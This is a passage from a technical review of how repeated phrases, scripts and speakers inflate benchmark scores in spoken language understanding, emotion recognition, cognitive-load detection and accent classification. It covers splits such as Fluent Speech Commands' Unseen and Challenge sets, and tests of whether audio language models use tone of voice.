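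The second split, called Challenge, also favours difficult test items. To find difficult speakers, Arora and colleagues ran Google's speech recogniser on the recordings and counted its substitutions (S), insertions (I) and deletions (D). The search then maximises

U = S − 0.05·|I − D| − 0.05·I − 0.4·D.

Substitutions raise the score because they tend to occur when speech is hard to recognise, while insertions and deletions lower it because they are more often a sign of a faulty recording or transcript.

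To find difficult phrases, the search minimises the overlap in *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words, between the test and training phrases. It measures this overlap with BLEU, which researchers normally use to compare a machine translation with human ones. With the weights that Arora and colleagues chose, BLEU multiplies the share of matching single words by the share of matching word pairs and takes the square root, with a penalty for short phrases. In the light-switch experiment, all four words of "switch off the lights" occur in the training phrases, as do two of its three word pairs ("off the" and "the lights"), so the overlap is √(1 × 2/3), or about 0.82.

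Even the challenge phrases contain few new words and mostly combine familiar words in new ways. On average, 91% of their single words and 70% of their word pairs match the training data, compared with 98% and 87% for the Unseen split's phrases.

### New phrases cost more than new speakers

Arora and colleagues trained four versions of Lugosch and colleagues' model on each split. One had no pretraining. The other three were pretrained, and training on the commands then updated only the intent layers, the word and intent layers, or all layers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

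| Test set | Speakers | Phrases | No pretraining | Intent layers | Word + intent layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | New | Seen | 96.8 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 |
| Random | Seen | Seen | 94.6 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 95.8 |
| Unseen speakers | New | Seen | 92.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 | 93.9 |
| Unseen phrases | Seen | New | 78.1 | 86.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Challenge speakers | New | Seen | 87.2 | 90.9 | 92.3 | 91.1 |
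| Challenge phrases | Seen | New | 68.2 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 74.1 |

The random split is the best baseline because its test set repeats speakers and phrases from training and has the same mix of people as the new test sets. Unseen speakers lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 points from this baseline, and unseen phrases lowered it by 7.5 to 16.5 points. Holding out two test sets also leaves less training data, but this probably matters little. When Lugosch and colleagues removed 90% of the training recordings at random, their pretrained models lost only 0.8 to 1.4 points on the official test set. A random tenth of the recordings still contains nearly every phrase.

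The phrase scores are less precise than one would expect from 3,971 test recordings. At about 121 recordings per phrase, the test set can hold only about 35 phrases, so each accounts for around three points of the score. When Arora and colleagues rebuilt the Unseen split with different random seeds, the phrase scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.0 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the speaker scores. The drop from the random split is much larger than these deviations.

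New phrases remain somewhat difficult even when every word is recognised correctly. *Two-Pass Low Latency End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (Arora, Dalmia and colleagues, 2022) compares speech systems with a classifier given the correct transcript. The classifier scored 100% on the challenge speakers, whose phrases all occur in training, but only 86.1% on the challenge phrases. The baseline speech system scored 97.5% and 78.5%. Adding BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, raised its phrase score to 82.3%. A large share of the errors on new phrases therefore probably come from failing to connect unfamiliar wording with an intent, while the speaker test requires little more than identifying a known sentence.

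### Why the official test set was easier than a random one

All four models scored 1.4 to 2.3 points lower on the random split than on the official one. If repeated speakers make a test easier, the scores should have been higher. The most likely reason is that the two test sets have different kinds of speakers. According to Arora and colleagues, the official test set has only native speakers of English, and speakers with other accents occur only in the training data. The random split has both groups in its test set.

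Google's recogniser had a word error rate of 27.8% on non-native speakers and 10.8% on native speakers. The separate rates for substitutions, insertions and deletions add up to only 16.2% and 5.1%, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain, but the gap between the groups is large either way. The recogniser's error rate was 6.5% on the official test speakers and 12.1% on the unseen speakers, who are as varied as the training speakers. Lugosch and colleagues had also noticed that their test set seemed easier than their validation set.

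Comparing the official split with a random one would therefore suggest that overlap in speakers lowers the score slightly. Comparison with the demographically matched set instead suggests that overlap raises the score by 2 to 3 points, as expected. Holding out speakers protects against memorised voices, but with only ten test speakers, the score also depends heavily on who they are.

### Differences that the official split hides

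On the original split, pretraining raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, which Arora and colleagues consider small for the computing it requires. But it raised accuracy by 7.9 to 10.2 points on unseen phrases and by 5.2 to 10.1 points on challenge phrases. A research team that had only the original scores could reasonably have decided to skip pretraining, and its model would then have been much less accurate on new wording.

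The contrast is less dramatic when measured by the share of errors removed. The best pretrained model cut the error rate by almost three-quarters on the original split, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and by less than half on unseen phrases, from 21.9% to 11.8%. Lugosch and colleagues had also shown the value of pretraining without changing the test set. With a tenth of the training data, the model without pretraining scored 88.9% and the best pretrained ones 97.9%. With the full training data, scores on the original split were so close to 100% that the benefit was easy to dismiss.

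Other differences are very small on the original split by any measure. Arora and colleagues added FastText word embeddings to the model in which only the intent layers could change. Accuracy rose only from 98.5% to 98.7% on the original split and did not improve for new speakers, but it rose from 86.0% to 88.3% on unseen phrases and from 73.4% to 75.5% on challenge phrases. Near-synonyms have similar embeddings, so it makes sense that the embeddings helped mainly with new wording. Still, each test set has so few phrases that gains of about two points are uncertain.

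Later systems give clearer results. *Bidirectional Representations for Low-Resource Spoken Language Understanding* (Meeus, Moens and Van hamme, 2022) compares its own model with Lugosch and colleagues' and with ESPnet-SLU, which builds on HuBERT.

| System | Original | Challenge speakers | Challenge phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosch and colleagues | 99.1 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| ESPnet-SLU | 99.6 | 97.5 | 78.5 |
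| Meeus and colleagues | 99.8 | 98.8 | 88.0 |

All three systems score within 0.7 points of each other on the original split. ESPnet-SLU handles difficult speakers much better than the oldest system but is no better with difficult phrases. Meeus and colleagues' model improves on both. They pretrained it to transcribe speech by filling in missing words from the context on either side, which may have helped it learn more about how words relate.

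Their results also suggest that a strong model does not need to have heard every test phrase. When they fine-tuned the model on 1% of the training data, or about 231 recordings, it still scored 95.7% on the official test set. If they drew those recordings at random, about 39% of the phrases would have been missing from training. In that case, the model must have classified at least 89% of the unfamiliar phrases correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the familiar ones. For this model, repeated phrases probably inflate the official score by only a few points.

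### A corpus in which no command repeats

Arora and colleagues repeated the exercise on Snips SmartLights, a corpus of 1,660 spoken commands for controlling lights. Every command has its own wording, so a random split can put the same speaker in both training and test data, but never the same sentence. For this corpus, the Unseen split has a single test set, where both the speakers and the phrases are new.

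| Model | Random | Unseen speakers and phrases | Challenge speakers | Challenge phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 60.4 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 45.2 |
| Intent layers | 83.2 | 78.5 | 73.2 | 67.4 |
| Word + intent layers | 88.0 | 80.9 | 82.6 | 75.3 |
| All layers | 85.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |

On SmartLights, pretraining adds 23 to 28 points even with a random split. This fits the idea that repeated phrases hid the benefit of pretraining in Fluent Speech Commands. However, SmartLights is also about eighteen times smaller, and Lugosch and colleagues found that pretraining matters more when data are scarce, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of repeated phrases from that of dataset size.

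The model without pretraining loses 33 points of accuracy between the random and Unseen splits, while the pretrained models lose 5 to 10. New speakers seem to be a greater problem here than in Fluent Speech Commands, since the model without pretraining did worse on challenge speakers than on challenge phrases. But each challenge test set has only about 125 recordings. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 4 points, so most of the differences between the pretrained models could be due to chance.

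A model's rank can also change between the two corpora. Meeus and colleagues' system scored about ten points higher than Lugosch and colleagues' on the challenge phrases of Fluent Speech Commands, but about four points lower on those of SmartLights. Meeus and colleagues suspect their model represents words such as "blue" and "green", or "bedroom" and "bathroom", too similarly. Treating related words alike helps a model handle synonyms, but it causes errors when the words call for different actions.

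### What a new split can and cannot test

Dividing one corpus in a new way rules out most of the other causes that can lower a cross-corpus score. Both of Arora and colleagues' test sets were collected by the same procedure and labelled under the same scheme, and their mix of intents is close to that of the training data. The drop on unseen phrases is therefore good evidence that the models depend on familiar wording. The evidence would be stronger if the same phrases had been used to test two models, one trained with them and one without, because the held-out phrases may be harder than the average phrase in the random test set. The Challenge split is certainly harder, because the search selected for difficulty. Arora and colleagues warn that the search may also have picked up noisy recordings and labelling errors, and they recommend using the Challenge split alongside the Unseen split.

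These splits do not include new intents, new microphones or commands that people made up on the spot. The phrases in Fluent Speech Commands all come from one company's employees, and a user's own wording could differ much more. Its two test sets also do not measure what happens when an unfamiliar person uses an unfamiliar phrase, which is the usual situation for a commercial voice assistant.

Researchers have since built similar splits on SLURP, a larger corpus with 72,395 recordings of 16,520 different sentences. *Out-of-distribution generalisation in spoken language understanding* (2024) presents splits with unseen words, new combinations of familiar elements, and a change of microphone. In the microphone split, the training data contain only headset recordings, although the original corpus also includes speech recorded from a distance. This lets experimenters control one of the conditions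 that normally change between corpora.

### Recent models and the original split

Researchers still use the original split, largely because *SUPERB* (2021), a set of standard tests for speech models, adopted Fluent Speech Commands for its intent task. In *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned nine pretrained speech models in eight ways each. Six of the 72 runs failed to learn the task. The other 66 scored between 98.2% and 99.7%, which is 69 to 10 errors on 3,793 recordings. *SPEAR* (2025) also compares new models on this task, and the pretrained ones score between 95.3% and 99.6%. Scores this high can still reveal a poor model, but they leave little room to distinguish good ones.

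Another set of tests, *X-ARES* (2025), covers general sound as well as speech. It lists Fluent Speech Commands as an intent task with 248 classes, which is the number of phrases, not intents. If those are the classes, the task is openly to identify sentences. The task still distinguishes between broader kinds of model. In *The CMU-AIST submission for the ICME 2025 Audio Encoder Challenge* (2026), accuracy ranges from 54.5% for one model of general sound to 97.3% for another.

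There seem to be no published scores on the challenge phrases for the spoken language models of 2025 and 2026, which combine a large language model with audio processing. The best known results, both from 2022, are 88.0% by Meeus and colleagues and 88.1% in *Multitask Learning for Low Resource Spoken Language Understanding*. Newer models may well do better, since they have learned from far more text.

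Some researchers use the recordings to test such models in other ways. *ProsodyLM* (2025) turns the official test into a task of predicting the next piece of text, and *DESAMO* (2025) uses 300 recordings of speakers aged 65 or over to evaluate a smart-home device. The overlap between the official training and test sets of Fluent Speech Commands does not matter if a model has not trained on the corpus. However, the corpus has been public since 2019, so developers would need to check that it was not in the model's original training data.

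Others test on entirely different corpora. In *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026) fine-tuned three speech-text models on some tasks and tested them on others, including banking requests in Indian-accented English. They checked whether the models relied on another kind of familiar text, the names of the labels, by replacing each name with an arbitrary symbol and supplying a definition of the category. After ordinary fine-tuning, the F1 of the model Audio Flamingo 3, averaged over classes and four test sets, was 0.77 with the original names and 0.45 with symbols. When they also used constantly changing symbols during fine-tuning, the scores were 0.77 and 0.66. Testing only with the original names would not have revealed that ordinary fine-tuning had left the model dependent on them.

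## Emotion and cognitive load: scripts and fixed sentences

Researchers usually want a model to judge emotion and mental effort by how someone speaks, or by voice and words together, whereas the words determine the right answer for a spoken command. If each sentence in the corpus tends to come with one label, a model can predict the label by recognizing the sentence, without judging the voice. This is a particular risk in acted corpora, where many speakers perform the same lines.

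### How IEMOCAP repeats its scripts

Many studies of emotion in speech use IEMOCAP, a corpus of about twelve hours of acted dialogue. To build it, Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008, *IEMOCAP*) recorded ten actors, one man and one woman in each of five sessions. Each pair memorised and performed three short plays, which the team chose from more than a hundred to cover happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state. The actors also improvised scenes, including one in which an airline employee tries to calm a furious passenger whose bag the airline has lost. The team tracked only one actor's face at a time, so each pair performed everything twice. Three evaluators judged the emotion of each turn, and the majority decided its label.

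Researchers usually keep speakers apart by testing on one session and training on the other four, but all five pairs of actors performed the same plays, so a scripted line in the test set can have eight other performances in training. *Scripted dialogs versus improvisation* (Busso and Narayanan, 2008) reports that the plays make up 55% of the corpus but contain only 1,489 different words, compared with 2,864 in the improvised part. The evaluators reached a majority on 66.9% of scripted turns and 83.1% of improvised ones. Researchers usually discard turns without a majority, so about half of the remaining turns are scripted. The improvised scenes also repeat, though less exactly, because different pairs acted out the same situations with the same target emotions.

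### Splitting by speaker and by script

In *Fusion Approaches for Emotion Recognition from Speech Using Acoustic and Text-Based Features* (2024, first presented in 2020), Pepino, Riera and colleagues tested how much this repetition matters. They trained two models to classify turns as happy, sad, angry or neutral. One model used measures of pitch, loudness, voice quality and the spectrum from the audio. The other used BERT embeddings of the transcripts. These embeddings depend on the whole phrase, so "sad" has a different vector in "I am very sad" than in "I am not sad at all". They divided IEMOCAP into five folds in three different ways.

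| Folds | Test speakers | Test scripts | Text model's score | Audio model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Seen | Seen | Inflated | Inflated |
| By speaker | New | Seen | Inflated | About the same as with strict folds |
| By speaker and script (strict) | New | New | Baseline | Baseline |

The text model benefited from familiar scripts even when the test speakers were not in the training data. The audio model benefited from familiar voices, or from other features of a familiar recording session such as the microphone, but apparently not from familiar scripts. Its measures describe the sound of speech in general terms, so it may be hard to identify a sentence from them.

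The strict folds also changed the test material, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Pepino and colleagues tested only on the third script and trained on the others. Some of the drop in the text model's score may therefore have occurred because the third script's words are a poor guide to its emotions. The script was evidently not much harder to judge by sound, since the audio model's score hardly changed even with less training data.

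The choice of folds also changed which size of text model scored best. The large version had four times as many units per layer as the small one, and its overfitting was visible only when neither speakers nor scripts repeated between training and test data. A team using the usual speaker folds to choose a model could easily have picked the one that was worse on new dialogue.

Pepino and colleagues used the strict folds for the rest of the study. They also tested on MSP-Podcast, a corpus of natural podcast speech labelled by crowdworkers. Its test set had 5,557 segments from 50 speakers absent from training. The table gives average recall (UAR) in per cent, and guessing would score 25%.

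| Model | IEMOCAP, strict folds | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 56.0 | 45.7 |
| Words, with GloVe | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Words, with BERT | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| Sound and words together | 63.9–65.1 | 56.5–59.1 |

Earlier studies of IEMOCAP had found words clearly more useful than sound. With strict folds, the best text model and the audio model nearly tied, so repeated scripts had probably created much of that advantage. On MSP-Podcast, where the speakers were not performing a shared script, words still did better than sound by about five points. Combining the two added about eight or nine points on each corpus.

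Many IEMOCAP studies do not even separate speakers between training and test data. *EMO-SUPERB* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which half of earlier studies divided the ten speakers' recordings at random. It proposes standard splits that keep both partners in a dialogue in the same set, because each actor's segments often contain some of the partner's speech. These splits separate speakers but not scripts. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (Tavernor and Mower Provost, 2025) also divides IEMOCAP by session to keep the speakers apart.

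### Predicting cognitive load from a list of sentences

Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. CLSE (Cognitive Load with Speech and EGG) is a corpus for recognising it from speech. Participants judged whether sentences made sense while memorising a series of letters, and their recordings are labelled as low, medium or high load. Each person contributed 75 recordings, for a total of 1,800.

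In *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán, Kesiraju and colleagues (2024) asked how well the sentence alone predicts cognitive load. They transcribed the recordings with Whisper, turned each transcript into a vector that represents its meaning, and grouped similar vectors. After manual corrections, they found only 81 different sentences in the corpus, or about 22 recordings of each. They then built a lookup table that ignores the voice and gives every recording of a sentence that sentence's most common label in the training set.

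Pešán and colleagues compared this table with two systems that use sound. The first is their rebuild of a system from a 2014 research challenge, and it uses i-vectors, which are short numerical summaries of a recording's overall sound. The second uses HuBERT. They tested all three on the original split and on a new split in which no sentence appears in both the training and test sets. The results table gives UAR on the test set.

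| System | Original split | Sentences separated |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| I-vectors | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| HuBERT | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The lookup table's score of 0.57 means that many participants must have met the same sentence at the same level of load. If the experimenters had paired sentences with loads independently for each person, the table could not have beaten guessing. Its fall to 0.33 is less informative, because a table has no entry for a sentence it has never seen. (Pešán and colleagues also report 0.33 on the new training set, which is puzzling, since the table should still fit the sentences from which they built it.)

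The audio systems provide better evidence. With new sentences, the HuBERT system lost 22 points and the 2014 i-vector system lost 13, but both stayed well above guessing, so the recordings probably contain some real information about load. HuBERT's lead over the i-vector system shrank from ten points on the original split to one with new sentences. HuBERT represents speech sounds in enough detail to identify words, so most of its original lead may have come from recognising the sentences. Repetition here seems to have created a difference between models that had little to do with the task, whereas in Fluent Speech Commands it hid real differences.

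The new split separates the sentences but puts the same speakers in both sets. Pešán and colleagues argue that this does not matter because every speaker experienced all three levels of load, so a voice alone cannot reveal the label. That rules out simple recall of a speaker's label, but a model that has learned how a person sounds under low and high load may still find it easier to tell the two apart. If so, the loss from removing repeated sentences is larger than 22 points.

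However, 0.52 may understate how well a system could recognise load from the voice. Sentences are still linked to load levels in the new training set, so a model can learn these links and wrongly apply them to test sentences that sound similar. Using different sentences for training and testing exposes this shortcut but does not stop the model from learning it. A corpus in which people said every sentence at every level of load would remove the link.

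### Guessing the emotion from the scene

Pešán and colleagues tried a similar approach on IEMOCAP. They took 5,502 turns labelled angry, happy, sad or neutral, and predicted each turn's emotion from the scene alone, by choosing the scene's most common label. This gave a UAR of 0.62, where guessing gives 0.25. A classifier that used the transcripts scored 0.61, whether people or Whisper had written them. The speech systems they used for comparison, with scores taken from earlier publications, reached 0.67 to 0.71. Predicting from the scene alone therefore scored only 0.05 to 0.09 lower than analysing the recording.

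This does not prove that the speech systems recognise scenes. An actor playing a passenger with a lost bag is likely to sound angry as well as talk about luggage, so a system that used only tone of voice could produce many of the same answers. Pešán and colleagues did not repeat the IEMOCAP experiment with new scenes, which would have shown how much the systems depended on familiar ones. The nearest evidence comes from Pepino and colleagues' text model, whose average recall on a new script was 55.2%, about six points below that of Pešán and colleagues' text classifiers. Repeated scripts may explain some of that difference, but the studies also used different models.

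### Sentences tied to one emotion

Meyer, Buschermöhle and Fingscheidt (2018) report a much larger drop in *What Do Classifiers Actually Learn?*. When they slightly changed how they split a popular emotion corpus, accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points. They concluded that the classifier had learned the linguistic content instead of the emotions. If repetition alone caused this drop, more than half of the original test items must have repeated sentences from the training set, and those sentences must have predicted the label almost perfectly.

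The design of SAVEE, an emotion corpus with four speakers, shows how a drop of this size could happen. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that each speaker recorded 15 sentences per emotion. Three of the 15 are used for every emotion, and the other 12 are each used for only one. If all four speakers read the same sentences, a lookup table from sentence to emotion would be right for at least 80% of the recordings. Most of the sentences have no emotional meaning, so a reader who did not know the corpus could not guess their labels. Holding out a speaker would not stop a model from memorizing which sentence goes with which emotion, because the remaining speakers would still supply the sentences.

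Other corpora repeat the same sentences across emotions, so a model cannot identify the emotion by memorising the sentences. The 91 actors in CREMA-D performed 12 sentences in various emotions, and RAVDESS also uses fixed sentences that actors say in several ways. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, warns that a classifier based on words will therefore not work on RAVDESS.

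### Do audio language models use the tone of voice?

An audio language model combines a speech encoder with a large language model and answers questions about a recording. People often use one without training it on the corpus being tested, so it may not have learned which sentences go with which labels. It can still judge emotion from the meaning of the words and ignore the voice. Most corpora can't be used to detect this, because people who say sad things usually sound sad. *When Tone and Words Disagree* (2026) gives an example in which the words and the voice conflict, where an angry speaker says "Well done—now we're both trapped." According to the paper, models that take "well done" literally give the wrong answer, happiness.

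Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called LISTEN to separate the two kinds of evidence. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions, based on existing corpora, cover neutral words in an emotional voice, words that match the voice, words that conflict with it, and sounds without words, such as laughter and sighs. Except for the wordless sounds, each model answered from the transcript, the audio, or both. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the five audio models.

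| Words | Always choosing the commonest label | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio | Gemini 2.5 Pro, audio and transcript | Qwen2.5-Omni, audio | Qwen2.5-Omni, audio and transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16.9 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 34.0 | 19.8 |
| Matching | 26.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 38.6 |
| Conflicting | 39.0 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| None | 32.6 | 15.7 | – | 22.7 | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models mostly "transcribe" instead of listening. The low scores alone are weak evidence for this, because the models also did badly when words and voice agreed. Given only the transcripts of those items, they chose the right emotion just 31% to 39% of the time. They seem to have been poor at this kind of question whichever evidence they used.

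The effect of adding a transcript is stronger evidence. The words are already audible in the recording, so a neutral transcript adds no new evidence about the emotion. Yet it made four of the five audio models less accurate. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 14 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7. The results for wordless sounds also support Chen and colleagues' conclusion, since every model did worse than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

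At the same time, the models did make some use of the voice. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy it would have if it gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to recordings at random. If a share p of its answers and a share q of the correct labels fall in a given category, this is

Σ p · q,

summed over all categories. On audio with neutral words, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.0%, compared with a baseline of 10.9%. The words could not have told it which emotion to choose, so most of the difference must have come from the sound. On audio with conflicting words, its lead over the baseline was only 9 points (38.5% against 29.5%). However, that part of the benchmark has just 381 questions, all from a collection of sarcastic clips from television.

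The models did even worse on the synthetic speech in *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which presents the same sentences in angry, happy, neutral and sad voices and explicitly asks about the speaker's voice. When the words conflicted with the voice, the accuracy of seven models ranged from 0.4% for GPT-4o-Audio to 14.6% for Audio Flamingo 3. A model that simply failed to detect emotion in the voice should score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four emotions, so the lower scores suggest that the words led the models to wrong answers. The comparison is approximate because the models answered in free text and a vague answer counted as wrong. Six of the seven did considerably better at judging a speaker's age or gender when the words suggested a different kind of person, with accuracies of 33% to 73%, so those models were not ignoring the voice altogether.

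### Information that reaches the model but not the answer

In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where four models lose information about the voice. They used seven styles (confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered) from Expresso, a corpus in which four speakers say the same sentences in different styles. They trained simple classifiers to identify the style from the models' internal activity, and tested them on a speaker who wasn't in the training data. In the later layers of the audio encoders, the classifiers were right 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, so the encoders had preserved the speaking style.

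They then asked three of the models to describe the tone of each recording, and sorted the answers into categories by keyword. To measure how much the answers depended on the words, they calculated

L = W / (W + S),

where W is the normalised mutual information between the answer and the sentence, and S is the same measure for the answer and the speaking style. Normalised mutual information is 0 when one thing gives no information about the other and rises as the link becomes closer. An L near 1 therefore means that the answers follow the words, and an L near 0 means that they follow the style.

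| Model | Styles identified correctly in answers | L | L with sentences in seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 19.7% | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Chroma | 22.6% | 0.844 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 53.7% | 0.272 | 0.020 |

Chroma described the tone of "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni gave different answers for different styles of the same sentence. Over the whole corpus, it identified whispering 94% of the time and laughter 85%, but sadness only 30% and confusion 4%.

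Koduru and colleagues warn against reading L as the percentage of an answer that comes from the words, because there are many more sentences than styles, which pushes L towards 1. When they sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven styles, L fell for all three models, but their order stayed the same. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than the values. The correction also weakens their division of the models into two types. They class both Chroma and Qwen2-Audio as driven by content, but Chroma's corrected L of 0.318 would put it below the halfway mark of 0.5.

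The gap between 82–85% in the encoder and 20–54% in the answers probably exaggerates how much information was lost. The classifiers had learned the seven styles from labelled examples, while the models had to describe the tone in their own words. When one speaker read a weather forecast sadly, Qwen2.5-Omni called the tone "sleepy", which counted as an error even though the model had evidently responded to slow, quiet speech.

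Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni mainly to training. The two have nearly identical encoders, but Qwen2.5-Omni was also trained to produce speech, which favors retaining information about how speech sounds. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in the component that connects the encoder to the language model, and comparing only these two models cannot show which difference is responsible.

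Specialised emotion recognisers can have a similar weakness. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that eight approaches, including ones based on HuBERT and Whisper, are less accurate when tone and words conflict, although most do well on three standard corpora. The models in all of these tests date from early 2026 or before, so the current leading models may do better.

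### When words are legitimate evidence

People express emotion in what they say as well as in how they say it, so a model that judges emotion from words is not necessarily taking a shortcut. Combei compared words and sound on MELD, a corpus of dialogue from the television series *Friends* with seven emotion labels. A classifier that used only the sound reached a weighted F1 (the F1 averaged over the classes in proportion to their size) of 49.3%. One that used only the words reached 51.5% with Whisper's transcripts and 60.9% with the corpus's own, so errors in the automatic transcripts probably removed much of the emotional information in the words.

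Repeated dialogues probably don't explain this result, since MELD's test set contains only one word-for-word copy of a training dialogue. Pepino and colleagues also found words more useful than sound on MSP-Podcast, where the test speech is natural and comes from new speakers. A model that a company uses to identify angry callers should take their words into account, since some callers say that they are angry.

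Whether reliance on words is a fault therefore depends on the task and on where the words came from. It is a fault in Xiong and colleagues' test, because the question is about the voice, and in CLSE, because the experimenters chose the sentences and the speakers' mental effort did not influence the wording. Interviewers' repeated questions can cause a similar problem in depression corpora. In IEMOCAP's scripted dialogues, reliance on words is only partly a fault. A furious line is real evidence of anger, and a model that has learned to interpret it could also recognize anger in a new line. But if the model has only learned how a particular scripted line usually sounds, that won't help it with other material.

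### Testing on another emotion corpus

Emotion recognisers usually do much worse on a new corpus. *SETEAB* (2026) reports results for models trained on one of IEMOCAP, MELD, RAVDESS and SAVEE and tested on each of the others. The best of the four models averaged 37.5% accuracy over the twelve combinations. *M4SER* (2025) reports a much higher figure, 75.9%, for a model trained on MELD and tested on IEMOCAP with four emotions. But that evaluation used 30% of IEMOCAP to tune the model and the rest to test it, so the corpus was not entirely new.

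Memorised sentences cannot explain all of these losses. In *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition*, Milner, Jalal and colleagues (2022) trained the same kind of audio model on four English corpora: IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, eNTERFACE (acted speech) and MOSEI (YouTube videos). They treated each emotion as a yes-or-no question and averaged the accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing scores 50%.

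| Training corpus | eNTERFACE | RAVDESS | IEMOCAP | MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eNTERFACE | 92.0 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| RAVDESS | 54.4 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| IEMOCAP | 51.2 | 56.2 | 64.1 | 49.4 |
| MOSEI | 61.2 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |

The RAVDESS column is the most useful for judging the role of repeated text, because its sentences do not reveal the emotion and its five test speakers were absent from training. Training on another corpus still lowered the score from 75.0% to between 52.0% and 56.2%. Familiar sentences might help a little, since differences in tone are easier to detect when the words stay the same. But a model cannot have reached 75.0% by recalling a label for each sentence, so most of the drop needs another explanation, such as different acting styles or recording conditions.

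The size of the drop also depends on the model. *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking* (Chetia Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) compared eight pretrained speech models on five acted corpora. The best was TRILLsson, which specialises in features of speech other than the words. With simple classifiers trained on CREMA-D and tested on RAVDESS, TRILLsson reached 72.4% and Whisper 64.6%. With training on RAVDESS and testing on CREMA-D, they reached 62.2% and 38.8%. In both corpora, actors say fixed sentences in several emotions, so learning which sentence goes with which emotion does not explain these differences.

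TRILLsson could even work across languages. A classifier trained on Greek recordings correctly classified 91.1% of recordings in Emo-DB, a German corpus, compared with 98.7% for one trained on Emo-DB itself. Transfer from German to Greek was less successful, at 73.9% compared with 93.4% for a classifier trained on the Greek recordings. Chetia Phukan and colleagues do not mention separating speakers in their within-corpus tests, so familiar voices may have raised those scores and made the losses look larger than they are.

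There is some evidence that scripts make transfer harder. In *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), a model trained only on the improvised part of IEMOCAP did better on almost all test corpora than models whose training included the scripted part. Those models could well have learned the lines of the plays, which would not help them on other corpora. But the improvised turns may also have helped because they were clearer examples, since Busso and Narayanan found that evaluators agreed about them more often and rated their emotions as more intense. In THAI-SER itself, adding scripted recordings to improvised ones did not make the model worse.

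Differences between evaluators also lower scores on new corpora, because people disagree about how emotional a recording sounds. Tavernor and Mower Provost trained a model on MSP-Podcast to predict the separate ratings of 1,998 people. For each evaluator of a new corpus, they used a sample of that person's ratings to find the most similar MSP-Podcast evaluator, and used the model's predictions for that evaluator. On all three new corpora, including IEMOCAP, this method predicted individual ratings better than matching evaluators at random or averaging the predictions for all 1,998. They did not retrain the model, so the improvement came entirely from matching evaluators more closely.

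## Accent classification and speech recognition: large and small effects of repetition

In most acted emotion corpora, each speaker performs several emotions, so a model cannot find the label just by recognising the voice. But a speaker normally has only one accent, so a model that recognises the speaker can infer the accent. In speech recognition, the label is the transcript, and knowing who is speaking reveals very little about which words they will say. As these differences would predict, repeated speakers inflate scores much more in accent classification than in speech recognition.

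### Twenty-four speakers and six accents

L2-ARCTIC is a corpus of English read aloud by 24 non-native speakers, four for each of six first languages: Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese. *Revisiting Accent Classification with DistilHuBERT* (He and Beigi, 2026) used 26,867 recordings from it, about 1,100 per speaker. A random split puts hundreds of recordings of every test speaker in the training data. A model could then get a perfect score by learning the 24 voices and the accent of each.

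He and Beigi reproduced a public accent classifier built on DistilHuBERT, a smaller and faster version of HuBERT. It correctly classified 99.76% of test recordings from L2-ARCTIC, but only 44.52% of recordings from other collections. They also trained new models to measure the effect of repeated speakers. With a random split, accuracy was 100%. For the speaker-disjoint split, they held out one speaker of each accent, trained on the other 18 speakers, and repeated this until every speaker had been in the test set once. Accuracy averaged 81.4% and ranged from 79.3% to 86.8%.

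The 55-point drop has more possible causes than the 19-point drop. The public model was tested on other collections, where the speakers, microphones, sentences, mix of accents and definitions of each accent all changed at once, while the new models were tested on held-out speakers from the same corpus, so mainly the voices changed. Some of the 19 points may reflect a smaller variety of training voices, because the speaker-disjoint models learn each accent from three people instead of four.

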